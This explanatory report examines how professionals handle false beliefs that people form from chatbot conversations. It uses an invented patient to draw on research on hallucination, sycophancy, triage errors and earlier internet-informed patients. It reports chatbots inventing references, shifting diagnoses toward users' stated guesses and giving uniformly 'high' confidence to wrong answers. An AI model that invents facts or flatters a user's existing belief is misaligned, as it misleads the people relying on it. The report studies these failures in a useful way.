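# How professionals detect and correct false beliefs that people bring from chatbots

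## What is a chatbot-shaped belief, and who has to deal with it?

A chatbot-shaped belief is one that was created, strengthened or reworded by a conversation with an AI chatbot. It may be true or false. People bring these beliefs to doctors, lawyers, accountants, teachers and librarians, who then have to work out what the person thinks, whether it is right, and what to do if it is wrong. Hutnyan notes in *Patient use of AI chatbots* (2026) that about a third of American adults asked a chatbot about their physical health in the past year, so such encounters are no longer rare.

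Marta, an invented example, packs parcels in an American warehouse. For a month, the fingers of her right hand have gone numb at night. A colleague had carpal tunnel syndrome, in which pressure at the wrist squeezes a nerve, so Marta asks a chatbot whether she has it too. It replies with several paragraphs that amount to a yes. She tells her doctor that she has carpal tunnel syndrome and needs a splint. A week later, she sees a lawyer. She has long felt that the warehouse works people too hard, but after another session with the chatbot she says "my employer breached its duty of care" and is sure she will win. Marta is also writing an essay on repetitive work for an evening course. She asks the college librarian for a journal article that does not exist, and she has its author, volume and page numbers ready.

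None of these professionals saw the conversations. They receive a diagnosis, a legal claim and a reference, each phrased much as if Marta had taken it from a good textbook.

### Why the answer is fluent whether or not it is right

In this report, a chatbot is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that converses in ordinary language. It uses a large language model, a statistical model of text that developers usually build in two stages. During pretraining, developers train the model on an enormous amount of writing until it is good at predicting text. During post-training, they adjust it further, partly with human ratings of its answers, to make the output more useful. When Marta types a question, the model generates a reply piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of what came before. Many chatbots can also search the web and use the results in their replies.

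Models learn spelling, grammar and the tone of a medical leaflet very well because these follow patterns that recur throughout the training text. Many facts follow no such pattern. For example, a stranger's birthday can't be predicted from their name. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses birthdays to explain a mathematical bound. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear there exactly once, we should expect the model, after pretraining, to give false answers on at least 20% of birthday facts. Removing every error from the training text would not solve this problem. Journal references pose a similar problem because their format is regular but their content is nearly arbitrary, so a false reference looks as tidy as a real one.

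Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models makes this harder to fix in post-training. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average, so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical model that abstains when unsure. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares this to a multiple-choice exam, where a blank guarantees a zero and a wild guess might be right. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the average score only when *p* was above one half. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters add to the incentive to guess because they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

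The result is what the field calls hallucination, a model's fluent statement that has no basis in fact, such as an invented citation. Clinicians usually use the word for a false perception, but here it has nothing to do with perception. Kalai and colleagues give an example close to Marta's essay. When they tested three popular chatbots without web search, each produced a different wrong title for Kalai's own doctoral dissertation. Web search and other remedies help, but *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) still finds the problem in state-of-the-art models.

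Marta's diagnosis arose differently. She named an illness in her question, and the reply favoured it. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what the user appears to believe or want. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also includes flattery and excessive validation. Friendliness alone does not qualify. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes that three conditions must all hold: the user gives some cue to a belief or preference, the reply shifts towards that cue, and the shift makes the reply a worse guide to the truth, for instance because it leaves a premise unexamined or omits a relevant alternative.

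Sympathy for a bad night's sleep does not meet the last condition. Neither does a reply that changes because Marta has added which fingers go numb, since that is a response to evidence. A reply that settles on carpal tunnel syndrome because her colleague had it, without mentioning that problems with other nerves can also cause numb fingers, meets all three conditions, even if she does have carpal tunnel syndrome. A sycophantic answer can therefore be true, and a doctor who confirms the diagnosis has not shown that the conversation was a sound way to reach it.

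### Creating, strengthening and rewording

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) distinguishes hallucinations, which introduce falsehoods, from sycophancy, which biases answers towards what the person already thinks. A chatbot can thus create a belief or strengthen an existing one, and accurate answers can do both as well. A chatbot can also give someone new words for a belief without changing its substance, as happened with Marta's grievance against the warehouse. The professional needs to know which of these happened because the sensible response differs.

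The chatbot created Marta's belief that the journal article exists. She had no view about the article until a reply described it, and nothing else in her life supports the belief. The librarian can search the catalogue and the journal's contents page while she watches, which should be nearly enough to correct it. Marta still needs a source on repetitive work, and someone ought to ask what else in the essay came from the same conversation.

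That approach would fail. If the doctor persuades Marta that chatbots are unreliable, she will return to what she thought before she opened one, that her hand feels just like her colleague's did. He needs to answer those earlier reasons, and he will hear them only if he asks. He also needs to address her confidence. Marta counts her hunch and the chatbot's reply as two sources, but if the reply was fitted to the hunch, there is only one. Batista and Griffiths treat this as a sampling problem. Examples picked to fit a hypothesis carry no information about whether it is true, yet even a perfectly rational person who mistakes them for independent evidence will grow surer with each one.

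Marta and her lawyer may misunderstand each other. She remembers long shifts without breaks, but "breached its duty of care" makes her account sound like a considered legal position. If the lawyer disputes the phrase, she may conclude that nothing wrong happened to her. If he accepts it, he may skip questions that he would have asked a client who just said that her hand hurt. It is better for him to ask what happened on those shifts and let her answer in her own words. Doctors face the same problem when a patient reports "neuropathy". The sensation is real, but the label may be wrong, and it can displace the details that would show whether it is right.

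One long conversation can do all of this to the same belief, and the person may not remember afterwards which part came from where.

### Two advisers whom the client cannot check

Marta consults these people because she cannot do their work, and for the same reason she cannot easily judge it. Economists call a service like this a credence good, meaning that the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, and the buyer often cannot tell even afterwards whether she got it. The term goes back to Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, distinguish ordinary goods such as petrol from clothes, which a buyer can inspect in the shop, and from wine, which she can judge once she drinks it. With a credence good, she may never be able to judge the quality. In an example from Dulleck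 and Kerschbamer's *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006), a car that needs only a small adjustment to the motor gets a whole new engine. The car runs afterwards, so the owner cannot tell that most of the bill was for unnecessary work.

Health care, legal services and financial advice belong in this class, as Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter point out in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices* (2023). Librarianship fits less neatly, because anyone with a catalogue can check whether an article exists, though judging its quality takes more expertise.

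Most of the economic research concerns fraud, meaning unnecessary treatment, insufficient treatment, or bills for work that nobody did. But clients of honest experts face much the same difficulty, because they can't tell that the expert is honest. They can reasonably want another opinion, and a chatbot offers one at any hour, often free.

Whether a chatbot solves the credence-goods problem or doubles it depends on whether the client can check its answer, and in medicine she usually cannot. Dulleck and Kerschbamer observe that a customer who can do the diagnosis himself may face no such problem, and *Directional AI Advice* (2026) accordingly treats generative AI as an information technology on the consumer's side. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, describes how the model could itself become an expert whose expertise the consumer cannot adequately evaluate. *What's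 the Difference?* (2026) says that lay users have few independent grounds for testing a recommendation about their own case. Kerschbamer and colleagues likewise say that consumers cannot tell whether a self-diagnosis from the web is correct.

So the doctor's advice now reaches Marta as a second opinion. If it matches the chatbot's reply, she will feel doubly sure, perhaps too sure, since she announced the diagnosis before he had looked at her hand. If it does not match, she has to choose between two advisers and can check neither. She will probably rely on what she can observe, such as friendliness and promptness, which Kerschbamer and colleagues say clients of experts can normally judge. A chatbot does well on both. Its limits are harder for her to see. It cannot examine her, as the Australian medical newsletter InSight+ stresses in *When your patient arrives with an AI self-diagnosis* (2026),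 and it has only the information she thought to provide.

A little knowledge can also weaken a client's position. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) reviews theoretical models in which dishonest experts overcharge or overtreat some clients more than others. The most likely victims are people whose own information points to a serious problem, because they accept an expensive recommendation more readily. An AI-informed patient (one who consulted a chatbot about the matter before the visit) is in that position if they arrive fearing the worst.

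### Four ways the belief can turn out

Once the professional has the facts, a chatbot-shaped belief falls into one of four groups. The table shows each group using a different version of Marta's case.

| Outcome | At the doctor's | At the lawyer's |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | Marta thinks she has carpal tunnel syndrome, and she does. | She thinks she must report the injury to her employer promptly, and she must. |
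| False alarm | She thinks the numbness means multiple sclerosis. She has been sleeping with her elbow bent. | She thinks the deadline for a claim has passed. It has not. |
| False reassurance | She thinks a wrist splint will settle it. The trapped nerve is at her elbow, and her hand is getting weaker. | She thinks she has years to file. She has weeks. |
| True in general, wrong for her | She thinks anti-inflammatory tablets are fine for a sore wrist. For most people they are, but she has kidney disease. | She thinks an injured worker can sue a careless employer. In England she could; in most American states workers' compensation generally replaces the suit. |

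It isn't always obvious which row a mistaken diagnosis belongs in. Carpal tunnel syndrome is no more alarming than a trapped nerve at the elbow. The error counts as false reassurance because it leads Marta to treat the wrist and neglect the elbow. The invented article is also false reassurance, because it makes her think a claim in her essay has support.

The table lists true beliefs first because a chatbot's advice can be correct. Emily Kirkpatrick, a clinical lecturer in Adelaide, told InSight+ about a patient who had uploaded photographs of a skin lesion to ChatGPT. It correctly advised the patient to see a GP and seek a dermatology referral for a biopsy. A doctor who assumes everything from a chatbot is wrong would have failed that patient. The chatbot will also sometimes be right when the professional's first impression is wrong, so a disagreement is a reason to look again before correcting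 anybody.

Hutnyan notes that chatbots can both magnify and minimise symptoms. People frightened by a chatbot's answer book an appointment, while those who are reassured stay at home, at least until something gets worse. Doctors and lawyers will therefore tend to see more false alarms than false reassurance, whatever the real proportions are.

The beliefs in the bottom row are awkward because they pass a fact-check. A lawyer who looks up whether workers can sue negligent employers will find that they can in some places. Kirkpatrick warns patients that a chatbot's recommendations may not reflect Australian practice, since many models were trained on American data. The professional can correct these beliefs more gently, by granting that the statement is right for most people or in another country, and explaining what is different about this person.

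### What the professional has to do

The first task is to help Marta by finding out what she believes and how firmly, testing the belief, and then confirming or correcting it without losing her trust. The second is to learn something about the model. Even a developer with a full record of Marta's conversations would not see the examination of her elbow, the filing deadline or the catalogue search that found nothing, because these came after she stopped typing, in other people's offices. This kind of information, about model failures that appear only in the user's later dealings with other people, is a downstream signal.

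The doctor hardly needs to know how the wrong diagnosis arose to treat a nerve at the elbow, but the chatbot's developer does need to know. The chatbot's reply may have been false, Marta may have misread a sound reply, or she may never have typed that the numbness was in her little finger. A note in her file that she had used a chatbot and was mistaken is equally consistent with all three explanations.

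## How does a conversation with a chatbot leave someone with a wrong belief?

Marta's wrong diagnosis may have started with what she typed, what the chatbot replied or how she read the reply, and a single conversation can go wrong at more than one of these points. Even if she didn't mention her little finger, the chatbot could have asked which fingers went numb. Most tests of chatbots would miss some of these errors because the researchers type in a complete description of the case and score the reply.

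### Testing the chatbot together with its user

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Three doctors had written ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache, and used a five-step scale, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, to agree on what the patient should do. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. The participants imagined themselves as the patient, chose a step on the scale and named the conditions they had in mind.

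The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. Three used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better at choosing what to do next than people without a chatbot, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

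In the conversation transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. So accuracy fell by roughly 25 percentage points while the person was describing the case and the model was interpreting it, and then by more than 30 points between the chatbot's reply and the person's final answer.

All four groups also tended to underestimate how urgent their scenario was. A doctor who sees only patients who have used a chatbot could easily blame it for falsely reassuring them, when people also underestimate urgency without one.

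The models in this trial are now outdated, and the participants were acting, without the fear or pain that could make a real patient either more careful or less. But the models scored about 95% on naming conditions when they worked alone, so a lack of medical knowledge can't explain most of the gap, and more knowledge alone would not close it. Chatbots that ask better questions and reply more clearly might. It is hard to tell from the research whether newer chatbots do this, because so little of it measures what people do with the replies. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* (Wang, RW and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 286 studies available by July 2025. Only 149 of them had human participants, and about half of those enrolled fewer than 100 people. The 2026 triage tests described below use newer models but no lay users.

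### Facts that never reach the model

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations from their study. In 16, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which gave the model little opportunity to suggest anything else.

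Marta has no reason to think it matters which fingers go numb. Doctors take a history because patients don't know which symptoms are important, and a chatbot that answers the question as typed skips that step. Lin, a family physician, argues in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* that chatbots need to get much better at asking for information that patients may not know is relevant.

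Small differences in wording can also change a chatbot's advice. Two participants in the Oxford trial sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Newer models sometimes ask questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models from early 2026 on 60 medical cases, worded as a patient might word them. By a keyword count, 37% of the replies asked the patient at least one direct question, from 17% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 52% for Gemini 3 Flash. In 60% of replies, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient had yet to check or report, such as a blood glucose reading.

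That is closer to what a doctor does. It also means the first reply is often incomplete, so someone who ends the conversation there leaves with only part of the answer.

### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot that lets users connect their medical records. The following month, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York published the first independent test of it in *Nature Medicine*. They tested how it handled triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care.

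*ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (Medical Economics, 2026) describes how researchers tested the chatbot. They wrote 60 cases across 21 specialties, and three doctors used guidelines from 56 medical societies to set the correct level of urgency for each. The researchers then ran every case in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race, sex and insurance, for a total of 960 interactions.

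ChatGPT Health rated 52% of the emergencies as less urgent than the doctors did. It handled textbook emergencies such as stroke well, but for less obvious ones, including diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin) and asthma progressing to respiratory failure, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In one asthma case, it identified the early signs of respiratory failure in its written explanation but still advised waiting. It also sent nearly 65% of non-urgent cases to a doctor when home care would have been enough. Its errors therefore went in both directions, towards moderate urgency, whereas directional advice leans consistently one way.

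The team also found that a banner pointing users to a suicide crisis line appeared less reliably when a user described a specific plan for self-harm than in some lower-risk conversations.

OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect normal use. According to Medical Economics, a spokesperson said that the company had built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people had access while OpenAI worked on its safety. The objection has some force, because the researchers' prompt required the chatbot to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (emergency department now), without asking any questions. But the team argued that real patients leave things out, so tidy written cases should, if anything, make the task easier.

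Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the same 60 cases through their six models to see how much the format mattered. They first noticed that the headline figure came from only four of the 60 cases, those with D as the sole correct answer. Two were cases of asthma and two of ketoacidosis. Each case had 16 versions, and ChatGPT Health got 33 of the 64 answers wrong, 28 of them on asthma. The six newer models gave the following results on the basic versions of these four cases.

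| How the researchers posed the case | How the model had to answer | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original test prompt | A letter, with explanation | 17% |
| Original wording, test instructions removed | In prose | 35% |
| Reworded as a patient might write | In prose | 50% |
| Reworded as a patient might write | One letter only | 21% |

Every miss in the patient-worded prose condition was a reply that the scorers classified as C, which meant seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Many of these replies were more urgent than that. For ketoacidosis without test results, the typical reply was hard to classify under a single letter. It described the symptoms as looking like ketoacidosis and advised the patient to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them.

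The answer format can also have the opposite effect. On an asthma case that Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care all 25 times when it answered in prose and in none of 25 when it answered by choosing a letter. Both Claude models answered correctly every time in both formats.

So 52% is not the share of people with an emergency whom ChatGPT Health would tell to wait. The replication doesn't show that the product is safe either. The team did not test ChatGPT Health itself, and they generated a new answer for each format, so the advice may have changed along with the scoring. Ramaswamy told NBC News that any doctor would send the patient in the asthma scenario to the emergency room, but the doctor who audited the replication did not think the asthma cases had to go there.

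### Guessing when the model does not know

A chatbot can also have all the facts about the person and still lack a fact about the world. What happens then varies a great deal between models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by an independent evaluation firm, measures factual recall in fields that include health and law. It rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and leaves refusals unpenalised. From the same results the firm calculates what it calls a hallucination rate:

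hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it doesn't answer correctly. If a model gets 66 out of 100 questions right, gets 17 wrong and declines to answer the other 17, its hallucination rate is 50%, although it gave a false answer to only 17 of the 100 questions.

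At the start of November 2026, the lowest rates on the firm's list were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Other leading models guess far more often. In its announcements, the firm reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in late October and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November, both at their maximum effort settings. A model that answers more questions correctly does not necessarily guess less. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest share of correct answers, 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon scored higher when wrong answers were penalised.

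Some of these figures are improving quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had cut the rate from 92% to 51% between one model and the next. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the September and November numbers are not strictly comparable.

The test concentrates on hard questions, so its results don't mean that 59% of all health questions get an invented answer. It also measures recall, which matters less when a chatbot looks things up. Any current model can describe carpal tunnel syndrome. Marta's request for an article on repetitive work is riskier, because the model may have no suitable article to recall and may guess instead.

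### When the patient names the illness first

Marta asked whether she had carpal tunnel syndrome instead of asking what makes fingers go numb. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (2026), Zuo, Wan and Wang measured how much a guess like hers can sway a model's diagnosis. They took 1,273 multiple-choice cases in the style of the American medical licensing exam and had GPT-4o-Mini play the patient. In the neutral version, the patient described the case fully. In the biased version, the patient had settled on a wrong answer, stuck to it through three rounds of conversation, and stressed whatever seemed to support it, but still included the facts that contradicted it. The model being tested then chose a diagnosis.

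All six models did worse with the biased patient, by 7 to 39 percentage points. GPT-4o fell from 82.3% correct to 73.8%. The much weaker ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo fell from 64.0% to 25.0%, the score expected from guessing among four options. Depending on the model, between 47% and 81% of the wrong answers matched the patient's own idea, compared with the third expected from picking among the three wrong options at random. That baseline is a little low, because the researchers had given the patient the most plausible wrong option.

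This result seems to meet the three conditions for sycophancy that Li and colleagues propose: the patient gives a cue, the diagnosis shifts towards it, and accuracy suffers. However, the simulated patient both named an illness and slanted the history, and a slanted history could also mislead a human doctor who has no wish to please. Zuo and colleagues describe the result mainly as an effect of framing, which sycophancy may amplify.

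The biased patients were also always wrong, so agreeing with them could only do harm. Real patients are sometimes right.

Warning the models about biased patients helped some and hurt others. Telling them to consider all relevant medical aspects helped every model, but only by 2.5 to 5.5 points. The choice of model made a bigger difference. The score of o1-mini, an early reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering), fell only from 87.2% to 85.1%. The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, so today's may resist a patient's guess much better than most of them did.

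There is another reason not to apply these percentages to real consultations. Bean and colleagues repeated their own trial with simulated patients instead of people. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the humans, and found different scenarios easy. Zuo and colleagues have shown that a stated guess can shift a diagnosis towards it, but how often this happens to someone like Marta is still unknown.

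### What people take from the reply

In the Oxford trial, the chatbot suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these suggestions were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random would have given about 34%. This suggests that participants could barely tell its correct suggestions from its incorrect ones, although the measure is indirect because they could also list conditions the chatbot had never mentioned.

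Some users steered the conversation away from a mistake, and one seems to have held back information to test the chatbot's suggestions against it later. Others relied on how the chatbot sounded. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

A chatbot's confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. *Kalai and colleagues* argue that ordinary grading of models rewards confident guesses. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) suggests that a model's own confidence rating can add little useful information. Each chatbot in the study rated its confidence alongside its judgement of urgency. Of 1,665 confidence ratings, 95.6% were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies whose urgency the chatbots rated too low, so the ratings would not have warned a patient about these errors.

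People may still trust such answers a lot. Zuo and colleagues cite earlier research in which users often found a chatbot's health advice at least as credible as a clinician's. If people trust good and bad advice about equally, the quality of their beliefs depends mostly on what the chatbot told them and which part of it they kept.

It is not easy to keep the right part of a chatbot's reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used two models to sort the prose replies into the four levels of urgency, and even with clear instructions the two disagreed on 11.5% of the patient-worded cases. A patient with ketoacidosis has to make the same judgment while ill. She may remember "see a doctor today" but forget the instruction to check her ketones first, even though the chatbot's developer would find the answer in the log defensible.

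Something similar may have happened to Marta. Those several paragraphs may have included a sentence about the little finger and the elbow, but she told the doctor that she had carpal tunnel syndrome and needed a splint.

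## What did earlier research find about patients who searched the internet first?

If Marta's fingers had gone numb in 2005, she would probably have typed her question into a search engine and picked from a page of links. Researchers called patients who searched the web before a visit "internet-informed patients". Doctors had much the same worries about them as they now have about people who ask a chatbot. The 2001 commentary *The Patient-Physician Relationship in the Internet Age* describes physicians' concern that patients would find misinformation or misinterpret what they read. Many doctors thought only qualified professionals could judge such material.

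### What doctors said about these patients

Murray, Lo and colleagues reported one of the first large surveys in *The Impact of Health Information on the Internet on Health Care* (2003). Between November 2000 and February 2001, they sent a questionnaire to 2,000 American physicians, and 1,050 completed it. Of these, 85% had seen at least one patient who brought information from the internet, but this was still fairly unusual, since more than half said fewer than a fifth of their patients had done it.

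A few memorable patients can distort a doctor's general impression, so the researchers asked a random half of the sample about the most recent case. The 430 doctors who could describe one rated the information at least somewhat accurate in 74% of cases and at least somewhat relevant in 82%. They believed 90% of the patients wanted their opinion on it. Some also wanted a change of medication (31%), a test (26%) or a referral (13%).

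| Effect of the information, in the doctor's view | Better | No difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship with the patient | 38% | 54% | 8% |
| Quality of care | 25% | 70% | 5% |
| Efficient use of time | 16% | 45% | 38% |

Doctors were most likely to report a worse relationship when they felt the patient was challenging their authority. Of the 68 who felt this, 35% said the relationship had got worse, compared with 3% of the rest. After Murray and colleagues adjusted for other factors, such as whether the patient's request was appropriate, the odds were still 14.9 times higher. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5.5 to 40.5, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a doctor who remembers an unpleasant visit may remember the patient as more challenging than she was.

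When doctors thought a request was wrong for the patient's health, 59% still did part of what the patient wanted and 4% did all of it. The researchers suggest they did so to protect the relationship or save time. A compromise can be sensible, but it can also leave a patient with an unnecessary test and the false belief that led her to ask for it.

Lu and Schulz (2024), in *Physician Perspectives on Internet-Informed Patients*, reviewed 22 studies of doctors' views. Most of the studies came from Europe and North America. Almalki and AlMubarak (2026), in *Navigating the artificial intelligence-informed patient*, note this limitation when they apply the review to patients who use AI. Many doctors had neutral or mixed views, but the balance varied. In a South Korean survey of 493 doctors, 16.6% said discussing internet information helped the relationship and 25.6% said it did harm. Far more of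 the American doctors had reported benefit than harm.

Lu and Schulz sort doctors' responses into two strategies. In the participative strategy, the doctor shows interest in what the patient found, goes through it with her, admits what he doesn't know and suggests reliable websites. In the defensive strategy, he refuses to discuss the material, sends the patient to a specialist or dismisses the internet altogether. One Swiss gynaecologist would tell patients that "on the Web you find everything and its opposite" and that they should forget it all and listen to him.

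Doctors who saw some good in patients searching tended to be participative, and those with a low opinion of it tended to be defensive. Among 38 German GPs, those who saw themselves as in charge of decisions discouraged patients from searching, while others looked at the information with them. The patient's behaviour also matters. In interviews, 17 Swiss doctors said they moved between the two strategies, becoming defensive when a patient seemed to understand little about health or showed no respect for medical expertise. Canadian family doctors liked patients who read up on a diagnosis they already had, but had much more trouble with those who arrived with a diagnosis of their own. Marta announced that she had carpal tunnel syndrome, so a doctor might well have responded defensively even if she was right.

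Nearly all of this evidence comes from doctors' descriptions of their own behaviour. One study in the review used recordings of 21 consultations, in which cancer specialists did respond in several of the participative ways. The review does not compare how accurate patients' beliefs were after each kind of response.

### Why patients hid their searches

Many patients did not tell their doctor what they had found online. Tan and Goonawardene (2017), in *Internet Health Information Seeking and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, reviewed 18 studies published between 2003 and 2015 and found that the most common reason was fear that the doctor would feel challenged. Other patients had tried to raise their findings before and met resistance. Some worried about embarrassing themselves because they were unsure how to explain what they had read, and some thought there was too little time or that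 the information wasn't important enough.

The patients' fear of a bad reaction from their doctor had some basis. In an American survey that the review covers, 49% of patients whose doctor seemed threatened by their information were seriously dissatisfied with the consultation.

Patients who did not tell the doctor about their internet search could still use what they had found. They asked extra questions, suggested a diagnosis or treatment without saying where it came from, or silently checked the doctor's advice against what they had read. Patients found it easier to speak openly when a relative was in the room or when the doctor asked first.

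The share of patients who told their doctor about their searches varied widely by setting. In an Italian survey, only 25% of people who searched for health information discussed it with their GP, while at a Saudi clinic, 72.5% of those who had searched before their visit discussed it with their doctor. The surveys of doctors therefore missed an unknown number of patients who had searched online, and defensive doctors probably missed more than participative ones. People have similar reasons to hide that they have used a chatbot.

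### Whether searching made people more accurate

*Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians* (Levine and Mehrotra, 2021) reports a study from April 2019 in which 5,000 American adults each read one of 48 short medical cases and imagined that it was happening to a close relative. They listed the three diagnoses they thought most likely and chose how urgently to seek care. They then searched the internet for an average of 12 minutes and answered again.

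Before searching, 49.8% of participants had the correct diagnosis somewhere on their list, and afterwards 54.0% did. Searching corrected the diagnoses of 9.6% and led 5.4% from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one. It did not change whether the other 85% were right. Judgements of urgency did not improve, with 74.5% correct before and 74.1% after. Everyone searched, so part of the small gain in diagnosis may have come from thinking about the case a second time.

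Martin, Quaye and colleagues (2019), in *A randomized controlled trial of online symptom searching*, did include people who did not search. They recruited 300 emergency patients in Baltimore with new, less urgent symptoms and randomly assigned them to three groups in the waiting room. One group used Google, the second used Google without its special health features, and the third did not search. Patients and their clinicians each listed three possible diagnoses. At least two of the three matched for 27.0% of the first group, 28.3% of the second and 23.8% of the third. These differences could easily be due to chance.

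Google employees co-wrote the study, but its result does not favor the company's product. The study also provides little evidence about longer searches at home, because the patients typically searched for less than four minutes. Almost half had already looked up their symptoms before they arrived. Only 13 of the 300 mentioned anything they had found online to the clinician.

Overall, searching the internet seems to have helped patients at best a little with identifying an illness, and hardly at all with deciding what to do about it. The Oxford trial of chatbots also found no improvement in decisions about urgency.

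### Whether searching made people more worried

Neither experiment found that searching raised anxiety on average. In Levine and Mehrotra's study, anxiety stayed at 3.3 on a five-point scale, but the participants were only imagining a relative's illness. Martin and colleagues studied real patients and also found no increase, but they took the second measurement after the visit, when a clinician might already have calmed patients frightened by their search.

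In *Dr Google in the ED* (2018), Cocco, Zordan and colleagues reported a 2017 survey of 400 adults at two emergency departments in Melbourne. Of these, 34.8% had searched online for information on the problem that brought them in. The share was 58% among those aged 18 to 29 and 14% among those aged 60 or over. Among the 196 people who regularly searched for health information, 40% agreed that searching made them worried or anxious, while 31% disagreed.

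About 80% of these regular searchers said that searching helped them understand their health provider, and 79% said that information from the internet never or rarely made them doubt their diagnosis or treatment. The team excluded people who came in with psychiatric problems, some of whom may be more prone to anxiety about what they read.

These findings can all be correct. If searching frightens some people and reassures others, average anxiety may not change. The Melbourne patients also described their habitual searching, while the experiments tested a single short search.

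In a Brazilian survey of 92 physicians, *Consulting "Dr. Google"* (2025), about 85% agreed at least partly that health information on the internet causes unnecessary fear or concern. Nearly half of the 92 agreed that this information benefits people in general.

### When a headache search ends at a brain tumour

The word "cyberchondria", a blend of "cyber" and "hypochondria", appeared in the media around 2001, according to *Cyberchondria and complexity* (Martino, Giacobello and colleagues, 2026). White and Horvitz, two Microsoft researchers, used it in *Cyberchondria* (2009) to mean an unfounded rise in concern about common symptoms after looking at search results and web pages. Theirs was the first large study of how this might happen.

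They first compared how often web pages and search results mentioned three possible causes of headache: tension, caffeine withdrawal and a brain tumour. Brain tumours accounted for 3% of these mentions in a sample of 40 million web pages, but 26% in the top ten results from Microsoft's search engine. About 1 in 10,000 Americans develops a brain tumour each year. Someone who judges what is likely from the search results would therefore become far too worried, even if every page were accurate.

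Next, the researchers analysed 11 months of browsing records from people who had agreed to share them. They found 8,732 people who had searched for at least one of 12 common symptoms and looked at what they searched for next. A search counted as an escalation if it moved from the symptom to a serious illness, such as from "headache" to "brain tumor treatment", or to more alarming wording, such as "severe chest pain". Of 11,158 sessions, 5.3% escalated, 7.4% moved to a harmless explanation, and the software detected no change in the rest.

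When the researchers read 250 of the sessions that the software had labeled "no change", they found a serious illness it had missed in 31% of them, which would raise the overall share to about a third. That estimate is probably too high, because it includes sessions in which the person searched for the illness before the symptom or typed both at once. In those sessions, the search results can't have given the person the idea.

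Escalating sessions had a larger share of medical pages from university, government and non-profit websites than sessions that ended in a harmless explanation, so reliable sources evidently did not prevent escalation. Of the 700 people who had either kind of session, only 21 had both. This suggests that some people were more prone to escalation than others, although the same worry coming back could also explain the pattern.

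White and Horvitz could not tell from the records whether anyone was anxious or just curious, so they also surveyed Microsoft employees. Of the 515 who replied, about one in five said that looking up basic symptoms often or always led them to read about serious illnesses. Only 3.5% considered themselves hypochondriacs. Just a tenth of the employees who received the survey answered it, and people who had had such experiences may have been more likely to reply.

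### The cycle of worry and relief

Later researchers narrowed the term "cyberchondria". It now usually means repeated online searching about health that raises anxiety and continues despite the harm it does.

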